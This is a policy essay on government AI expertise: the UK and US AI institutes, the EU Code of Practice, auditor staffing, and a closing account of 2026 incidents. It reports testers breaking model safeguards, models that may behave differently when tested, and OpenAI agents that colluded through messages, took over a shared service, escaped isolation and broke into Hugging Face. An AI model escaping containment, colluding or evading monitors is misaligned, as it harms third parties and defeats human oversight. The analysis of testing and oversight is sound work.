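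AISI is fairly strong evidence that a government can recruit capable people to test frontier models. But it took an unusual effort, with backing from the prime minister's office and special hiring rules, and it's unclear how many other countries could do the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. If each wanted a hundred specialists, together they would need a thousand, and the companies are recruiting from the same pool.

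### What the testers found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

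The FDA, by comparison, aims to decide on an ordinary drug application in ten months. AISI's six days are counted from the public announcement, so its staff may have started earlier, and they produced a report, not a decision. Even so, a public body produced evidence about a new model quickly enough to inform the debate over it. The pacing problem is less serious for testing than for legislation, because testers can start on a new model without waiting for a rule change.

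That spring AISI also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack against a company's network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and the institute found that the models could complete it much faster.

AISI tests safeguards by trying to get past them. Its specialists needed about six hours to make OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model give hacking advice it was supposed to refuse. By May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating models before their release.

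The developers' own documents support these claims. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The companies had little reason to exaggerate an outsider's success in breaking their safeguards. They had presumably tested the safeguards themselves, so AISI probably found things they had missed.

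AISI passes its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. In Computer Weekly, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes the aim as finding and fixing vulnerabilities before people use the systems widely.

These results show that safeguards can fail, but they are much weaker evidence of how often they fail in ordinary use. A skilled team with good tools needed six hours to break one model's safeguards. A regulator would also want to know what share of less skilled attempts succeed, how much the resulting advice would help an attacker, and whether the same team needs longer for each new model. Outside researchers without government backing also regularly find gaps, so breaking a model's safeguards is not a very demanding test of an institute's expertise. AISI's early access is more distinctive, because it lets developers fix gaps before release.

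In the delegation example, outside testers who point out a developer's mistakes lower u, the developer's own uncertainty, but don't change b, the divergence of interests. With b at 0.2, the public's expected loss can't fall below 0.040 even if the testers remove every mistake.

Testing could also reduce b if bad results became public, since customers and politicians might then make weak safeguards expensive for the company. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of a weakness would help people exploit it, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough AISI's tests are or whether a developer acted on them.

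### How much the testers can see

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access to a model, in which testers send questions and read the answers much as a customer would, from white-box access, in which they analyse the model's internal workings. Grey-box access falls between the two. Testers may also need access to more than the model, such as usage data or the company's facilities.

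Deeper access matters most when a model's answers may mislead. If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, a tester who can only read its answers may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. AISI also studies whether models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A tester who can also examine a model's internal workings probably has a better chance of noticing this.

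AISI reports that close collaboration gives it "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the leading models. Both could be true if the companies discuss their general methods but hold back the details. Either way, the companies choose what to share. The FAA had legal power over Boeing and still learned only part of the truth about MCAS, so AISI, which lacks such power, should expect gaps in what it is told.

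An institute can also lose its access to models. In August 2026 Narayan called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*, which adds that only the United States also had it. The next month Politico reported that the White House had asked the laboratories to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that Narayan said on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government.

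Even a seventeen-day interruption could cover the whole period between a model's completion and its release. The episode also showed that AISI depends on the goodwill of both the companies and a foreign government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its access for granted, and that only legislation could let it compel companies to share their models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, likewise says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

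AISI's dependence on the companies' goodwill could affect what it publishes as well as what it sees. If a company can withdraw its models, AISI risks losing access whenever it embarrasses that company in public. The companies have themselves published some unflattering results from AISI, which is mildly reassuring, but AISI still has an incentive to be tactful.

### The American institute

The United States has more of the leading developers than Britain but a much smaller institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has regular funding of $10 million a year. Transformer puts its total for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

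Some industry insiders doubt CAISI's expertise, but Transformer reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. So even a poorly funded public body can attract a prominent specialist. But the companies' documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list no vulnerabilities that CAISI found. It may have found some and kept them confidential, or it may have had too few people to look.

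CAISI's political position is also weaker. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a respected former researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

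That year the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI had a minor role in both decisions. Its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's model could do, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the outcome depended much more on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former AI czar.

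Decisions of this kind shouldn't rest on a technical assessment alone, since they involve trade, diplomacy and acceptable risk. But the officials responsible appear to have made little use of the specialists they had nearby, so hiring experts doesn't ensure that anyone will listen to them.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen CAISI. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million for it, slightly more than AISI's £66 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its funding to $20 million and write its role into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish. That bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave the standards agency that houses it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department entirely, since the department's main purpose is economic growth. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict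 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### Expertise, access and authority

The two institutes suggest that a government can lack three things that are often lumped together as expertise: expertise itself, access and authority. Expertise means having people who can design a good test and interpret the result. Access means being able to examine the model and the relevant records. Authority means being able to make a developer act on the result. AISI has a good deal of expertise and fairly good access, but no authority over developers. In Washington, officials with authority made their decisions largely without the government's own experts.

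In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including vulnerabilities that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the model anyway, and wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

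Anthropic may have fixed the weaknesses, or reasonably judged that the remaining danger was small, so the release alone doesn't prove that it ignored the results. But although a public institute had helped establish how the model behaved, Anthropic still decided whether its safeguards were adequate and how much risk was acceptable.

The government has mostly defended this division of labour. In a written answer in April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said AISI's role was to build an evidence base to inform government decisions. By August he was willing to consider compulsory testing before release. In his October speech he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no power to enforce this. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala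 Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objects that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

In November a House of Commons committee proposed a clearer division of responsibilities. It found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under the committee's plan, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's claims, pause dangerous training, and delay or prohibit a release.

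Keeping AISI separate from the regulator may encourage developers to be more candid with its testers, who have no power to block a product. Pilots may be more candid with the NASA unit that collects their error reports for the same reason.

The disadvantage is that the new regulator could have authority but little expertise of its own. It would have to rely on AISI's account of a model or hire from the same small pool of experts. If AISI passed on everything it learned, developers would soon treat it as part of the regulator and become more guarded. But the regulator would be deciding with incomplete information if AISI withheld some of it to keep their trust. A legal right of access, which the committee also wants, would make this choice easier because AISI would no longer need the companies' trust to see their models.

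Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access and to help Britain's private testing firms grow. For example, it could help set the requirements firms must meet to test models for critical infrastructure, and an accreditation body could then certify them. Their proposal would make good use of Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which evaluators in several countries already use. But an institute that promotes an industry may find it harder to criticise that industry's work, and the public would still need someone to act on the test results.

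Public expertise also has to reach elected politicians. On 7 September, Byrne (2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a parliamentary committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for an answer. AISI then proposed a date when members would be away. This may have been only poor administration, but an institute that keeps much of its work confidential has all the more reason to be available to Parliament.

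### Former laboratory staff

People from the laboratories can bring tacit knowledge that no disclosure law would capture. Someone who has trained and tested models at OpenAI may recognise when a company's result looks too good, or know which question the company has avoided in its documents. AISI has built some of its know-how into Inspect, software that lets other testers run the same kinds of tests. But testers can't rely on software to decide which danger to look for next, so governments still need experienced people.

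That experience loses value fairly quickly. A researcher who left a laboratory in 2023 worked on models that it has since replaced several times. AISI staff keep some of their knowledge current by testing each new generation of models, but they learn less about how companies train them, which the companies reportedly keep secret. Short appointments bring in people with fresher experience, but a tester on a 24-month term may leave soon after learning to do the job well in government.

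Former employees may also trust an old colleague's word too readily, or share the laboratories' assumptions about which risks are serious. Downer noticed something similar in aviation, where regulators and manufacturers had the same idea of what made an aircraft safe. Former employees may instead be biased against a laboratory, since some people leave a company because they distrust it.

Shareholdings are easier to deal with because a government can see them. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a disclosure by the science department that then housed the institute, sets out the terms he accepted in June 2023:

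- He could not hold investments directly related to the institute's work. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two other companies within its scope, and arranged to make no personal gain from his stake in Stability AI.
- The sale price was the value on the date he became chair, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards.
- He would take no part in decisions to buy from companies in which he had a financial interest.
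- He would not share non-public information from his role with outside interests.

He kept his job at an investment firm but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within AISI's scope.

The rule about price was expensive for him. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value seemed likely to reach $900 billion. Ignoring later share issues, a stake worth £10,000 at the earlier valuation would be worth about £2.25 million at the later one. Even a scrupulous person with that much money in Anthropic might find it hard to judge its models impartially, so the rule seems justified. But it could also deter candidates. A young researcher whose savings are mostly shares in a former employer would give up much more than the difference in salary by joining AISI.

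People also move from government to the laboratories. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, took a job at Anthropic in 2026. According to a letter to Parliament from the minister responsible for ARIA (McDonald, 2026), officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed on restrictions in August under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. He would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would prevent information he had gained as chair from being used to the company's advantage. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September, and four days later Clifford resigned as chair, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work.

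Clifford was to stay until 6 November while the government found a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree to any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on Clifford and his colleagues recognising which decisions might help Anthropic, which is difficult because the agency's research funding can affect the whole AI sector.

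Sunak, who created AISI, has also become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that Anthropic deals with the British government and that Sunak, as prime minister, was accountable for the government's decisions. Neither Sunak nor Clifford tested models, so their moves are poor evidence about whether AISI's testers are lenient. The moves do show that Anthropic values people who know how the British government works. More than half of the FDA cancer-drug reviewers who left the agency later worked or consulted for industry, and AISI's testers will have similar opportunities.

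In Washington, by contrast, Burns's connection with Anthropic, his former employer, seems to have helped end his government appointment. A government that wants people with recent experience of frontier models will have to recruit from a handful of companies, any of which may be out of political favour when the recruit arrives.

### How many people it would take

If public testers need more staff, other industries may indicate how many. Stein and colleagues compared nine systems for auditing risky products or companies, mostly in the United States. They asked who designs each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the possible harm was large and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market.

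The staffing comparison covers seven of the nine systems. To adjust for size, Stein and colleagues divided each regulator's audit staff by its industry's revenue, then multiplied the ratio by $25 billion, their figure for the size of the US AI industry in 2024.

| What the regulator audits | Audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical specialists | Access to company information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
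| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% | On demand |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% | If it suspects a problem |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% | Limited |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% | Limited |
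| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% | If it suspects a problem |

They conclude from the systems at the top of the table that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. They would have government specialists or government-appointed experts carry out the most sensitive tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors, under public supervision, could check companies' governance and most of their security, and run simpler black-box tests.

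The paper acknowledges that its numbers are rough. For aviation, it assumes that the FAA divides its staff evenly among several duties, and it counts people who inspect airlines as well as those who certify designs. This is why its total of 1,800 is so much larger than the FAA's roughly 400 certification engineers. The nuclear estimate is even rougher, because it starts from 36 people and a market of about $0.54 billion, and scaling up to $25 billion multiplies the staff by about 46.

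Revenue may also be a poor guide to how much testing AI needs. If a developer's sales doubled while it released the same number of models, the method would call for twice as many auditors, although the models might take no longer to test. The study also describes how governments staff their audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work. The FAA, for example, had specialists and a right to information but still approved the 737 MAX.

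Stein and colleagues checked their conclusion by estimating the work needed to test a single model. They thought that within one to three years, if the risks proved serious, each of four demanding kinds of test might occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. The four were attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities, deeper tests of what the model can and tends to do, studies of how people interact with it, and studies of its effects on society. Together they would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. A government that tested a dozen major models a year (a number chosen for illustration) would need 40 to 400 full-time staff for these tests alone. That range is too wide for planning, but it suggests that an institute of ten or twenty people would be too small.

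AISI's staff of about 200 is at the lower end of "hundreds". Only a little over half of them need to be technical, compared with at least 70% at the regulators of aircraft and medical devices. They also do research and advise ministers. If AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, then CAISI has fewer than about 70, although it serves the country whose size Stein and colleagues had in mind. Unlike the regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft, neither institute has the right to demand information from a company at any time.

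## The European Code of Practice: a standard drafted by outside experts

The British and American institutes can test only what developers agree to show them, but the European Commission has a legal right to demand information about frontier models. It also has a safeguard standard that the developers did not write. The right and the standard are both based on the AI Act, an EU law that came into force in August 2024.

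The Act places extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the duties apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

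The Code of Practice explains how a developer can carry out these duties. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that a company that follows the Code is presumed to comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more guarded, stating that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance.

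Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines. Developers have a longer grace period for models that were already on sale when the duties began.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, appointed 13 experts to draft the Code. According to the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome.

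Nine of the 13 led the Safety and Security chapter. Its three chairs were Matthias Samwald, who studies medical AI in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern machine learning; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, also worked on *From Principles to Rules*, so the Code is partly a test of that paper's advice.

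The drafters began work in October 2024, after a consultation that drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft came out that November and received 354 responses, and the second received 336. A third followed in March 2025. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

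Developers could answer the same surveys as everyone else and also had their own workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups thought the companies had too much influence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the four working groups, complained in its published objections that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". The Ada Lovelace Institute said the drafters had considerably weakened the safeguards since the first draft, and that the Code drew largely on the companies' existing practices.

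The number of commitments for the most advanced models fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. This was partly because the drafters merged related duties, but some duties also became weaker. For example, whistleblower protection had its own commitment in the second draft, but the final text lists it among the examples of a healthy "risk culture".

McCarty's model predicts that rules will resemble an industry's own practices when the rule-makers can learn only from the industry. The European drafters also had academic research and their own technical knowledge, so the model doesn't fully apply. But companies had written most of the existing safety frameworks for frontier AI, and any drafter would probably have started from those.

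### How one requirement changed

Developers openly objected to the rule on independent testing, so it is a good place to look for their influence. AI News reported that the first draft only encouraged developers to work with independent experts on risk assessment. The second draft had a separate commitment on external assessment. The third, according to the industry association techUK (2025), required companies releasing models with systemic risk to have outside experts evaluate them. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some technology industry bodies called these assessments "burdensome".

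The requirement survived with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must pose no materially different danger. A developer is also exempt if it searches for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

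The first exception is easy to defend on technical grounds, because retesting a model that can do nothing new would take up scarce evaluators' time for little benefit. The second reflects a real shortage of evaluators, but a developer can make it worse by offering them poor terms or too little time. The second exception therefore needs more scrutiny from the AI Office, to which the developer must justify not using an outside evaluator.

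The industry objected to the cost of the tests, not their feasibility. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, 98% thought that independent audits before release were technically feasible. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that the audits would reduce that risk. Companies know their own costs best, and those costs can be disproportionate to the benefit. But companies also have an obvious interest in whether the costs are judged disproportionate, and the survey gives little reason to think that the drafters had misunderstood the technology. Neither the objections nor the final text shows which comment led to which exception.

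The final rule is otherwise fairly demanding. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

The drafters gave up more on measurement. The second draft included provisional "Key Performance Indicators", some of them numerical, to track how well a company carried out each measure. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with stronger reporting duties. This made the Code shorter and less likely to go out of date, but left developers to decide what counts as good performance.

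### What the text decides and what it leaves open

Under the final text, a developer writes a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework divides each major risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and sets out the safeguards each tier requires. The developer tests its model, compares the results with the tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

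| Question | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks must it assess? | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which other systemic risks its model poses |
| When must it assess them? | Before release, and again after important changes | When to run lighter tests during development |
| How secure must the model be? | Secure against insiders and against about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million | Which stronger attackers to expect |
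| How much risk is acceptable? | The criteria must be justified in advance and include a safety margin | The criteria, and the size of the margin |
| May it release the model? | Only if the risk is acceptable | Whether the model meets the criteria |
| How soon must it report an incident? | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | What to investigate first |

The security requirement resembles the floor in the delegation example. Every developer has to protect its models against at least a capable criminal group, and a developer that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service must plan for that too. The Code also lists specific protections, such as encrypting stored models, but lets developers use alternatives that serve the same purpose.

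The Code sets no such floor for acceptable risk. Suppose two developers find that their models raise a novice's chance of completing a hazardous laboratory task from 10% to 25%. One has set its limit at 20%, including the safety margin, and the other at 30%. The first must add safeguards or hold its model back, while the second may release its model. Both could be following the Code if they justified their limits. The AI Office could challenge the second company's reasoning, but the Code contains no figure to compare with the 30%.

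CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that requiring companies to set the criteria beforehand gives some protection, because a company can't adjust its risk tolerance just before a release. The protection is limited because a developer may revise its framework between models. It must explain each revision and keep the framework at least "state of the art", but the Code doesn't forbid a higher limit if the company can justify it.

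The glossary also gives developers some collective influence. It defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Code often requires the "state of the art", which means something more advanced, so the companies can't lower every requirement by agreeing to do little. But they still set the baseline from which the AI Office has to measure progress.

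The Code therefore rejects the conclusion that developers should set their own standards, but accepts part of the reasoning behind it. Nine outsiders were able to decide which dangers every company must examine, who should check the results and what the regulator should see. They left the choice of tests and most safeguards to the developers, whose knowledge is most useful there. But they also let developers decide first how much risk is acceptable, a question on which those companies have no special authority. The Basel Committee delegated less, because it let banks estimate their risks but set the tolerated chance of failure for them.

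The drafters had reasons for not setting a limit on risk themselves. Most of these risks have no agreed unit of measurement, and the chairs and vice-chairs referred to "challenging legal constraints" in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. An advisory group of 13 people would also have had a weak claim to decide how much danger 450 million Europeans should accept. But that is a reason for elected politicians, rather than companies, to set the limit.

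The AI Office can at least see how a company reached its decision. Each report must include the results of all relevant tests and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Five samples alone are weak evidence, because if a model misbehaves in one test run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will show it. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, which would let its staff rescore a test much as FDA statisticians repeat a drug company's analysis.

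California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, leaves more to the companies. It requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, but no outside code specifies what a framework should contain in as much detail as the European Code does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this approach because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and lawmakers need more evidence before they write stricter rules. Public bodies are meant to verify the companies' claims, and the report urges California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate them. It lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still faces. Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair of the European Code, so she evidently sees merit in both approaches.

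### Keeping up with the technology

The chairs and vice-chairs recommended that the Commission review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance in between. A two-year cycle would put the first revision in July 2027. According to the third draft, companies would have to sign an update before it bound them as signatories, so a developer could refuse one it disliked.

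Developers revise their own frameworks more often than the Code is revised. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force that November. Google DeepMind had reached version 3.0 on 22 September, and the latest frameworks from Meta and xAI were also newer than the Code, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic dated from April and May. The Commission's website still offered the July 2025 text of the Code in September 2026.

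This comparison makes the Code look slower than it is, because the Code leaves most of the technical detail to the companies' frameworks. A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if an incident or a new ability casts doubt on it. It must also update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Much of the standard can therefore change without anyone amending the Code, but developers control the part that changes fastest. Frequent revision doesn't always improve a standard either, as Anthropic showed when it retreated from one of its safety commitments.

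The Commission can also clarify the text without changing it. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The report interprets one of the ten commitments and includes a detailed checklist. It is useful, but it took 15 months and concerns company organisation, which changes much more slowly than AI models do.

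The Code's general categories have remained relevant. *Regulating AI Agents*, which applies the safety chapter to systems that act with little supervision, finds that the chapter already covers risks such as models colluding with one another or failing to coordinate. The drafters also asked developers to report signs that a model's written reasoning, which testers use to monitor it, was becoming harder to read. In November 2026 the Commission was asking developers about reports that new models were harder to monitor.

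Specific numbers have lasted less well. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. But they warned in July 2025 that the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years, including many no longer near the frontier. The threshold is in the Act, although the Commission can update it. The Code's definition of its hypothetical attackers may also need revision, because ten hackers with the AI models of 2026 could probably do far more than ten hackers in 2025. The definition includes major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but it doesn't mention AI tools.

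So the Code supports a limited version of the pacing argument. Public rules go out of date when they contain technical figures that nobody updates, but a list of dangers and a duty to reassess them can last much longer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, also says the Act can keep up, partly because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. She has an interest in saying so, and the Commission has been enforcing the rules for only a few months.

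### Who signed, and who checks

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists most of the leading Western developers as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must find another way to show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list.

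Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Neither complaint depends on the drafters misunderstanding how models work. Meta still has to obey the Act, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has promised stricter checks on companies that don't sign.

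Signing also gives companies a continuing say in how the Code is applied, because the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. The taskforce can draw on developers' knowledge after drafting ends, but it could also let them soften requirements through interpretation, with less public attention than the drafts received.

The AI Office's ability to resist this depends on its staff. In July 2025 the chairs and vice-chairs praised the specialists it had hired but wanted many more. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They urged the Commission to recruit with its own headhunters, as Britain's AISI does. They also worried that existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

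The Commission has since added outside help and can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. In November 2026 the office presented a review of recent AI capabilities, incidents and progress in automating AI research, so it now appears to be tracking frontier AI. But experts who advise on a panel can't replace employees who spend months examining one company's tests.

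The AI Office used its new powers within a month. In late August 2026 it sent questions about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release to recipients including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. It sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

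That last power matters most to the expertise argument because it lets a public body check a developer's claims without relying on the developer's goodwill. It also needs the most skilled staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

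In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response.

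## The 2026 incidents: how well developers knew their own systems

The Commission's questions will be useful only if OpenAI and Anthropic can explain what their models did. As Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, people outside the field are often, and rightly, alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own models work.

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI developers only set the conditions for training, which produces a huge collection of numbers whose individual roles nobody chose. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million recognisable concepts in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. He expected it to take another five to ten years to develop a reliable way of diagnosing models from the inside. Until then, he wrote, developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour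 they didn't intend, and they can only discover that a model can be tricked into ignoring its safeguards by finding a trick that works.

This leaves open whether developers know enough to write a safeguard standard. Experience had shown doctors what aspirin did, so they prescribed it for some 70 years before scientists worked out how it relieves pain. Developers could likewise write a standard without fully understanding how their models work if their tests reliably predicted how a model would behave and whether a safeguard would hold. Otherwise, a developer may know far more than any regulator and still not know enough. In the delegation model, the developer's own uncertainty reduces the benefit of deferring to the developer.

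Amodei did not want governments to mandate tests of a model's inner workings yet, since it was unclear what such a law should require. That is reasonable for a science at such an early stage. But the 2026 incidents involved the much simpler safeguard of keeping a model under test away from other people's computers.

### What OpenAI's safeguards assumed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. This made the isolation of the test environment more important than usual. OpenAI described the events in a technical report on 26 August.

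The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software through a shared internal service. OpenAI assumed that this service wouldn't give them a way out. It also expected the agents to work separately and had not planned for what they might do when a task was impossible. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI checked, it found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

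OpenAI says these controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Its monitoring was also uneven. In another August statement, OpenAI said it had focused on models its staff were using and on training its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's report makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what people knew at each stage.

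| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this at around the time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service during a test | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test and let the run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken it over, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
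| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
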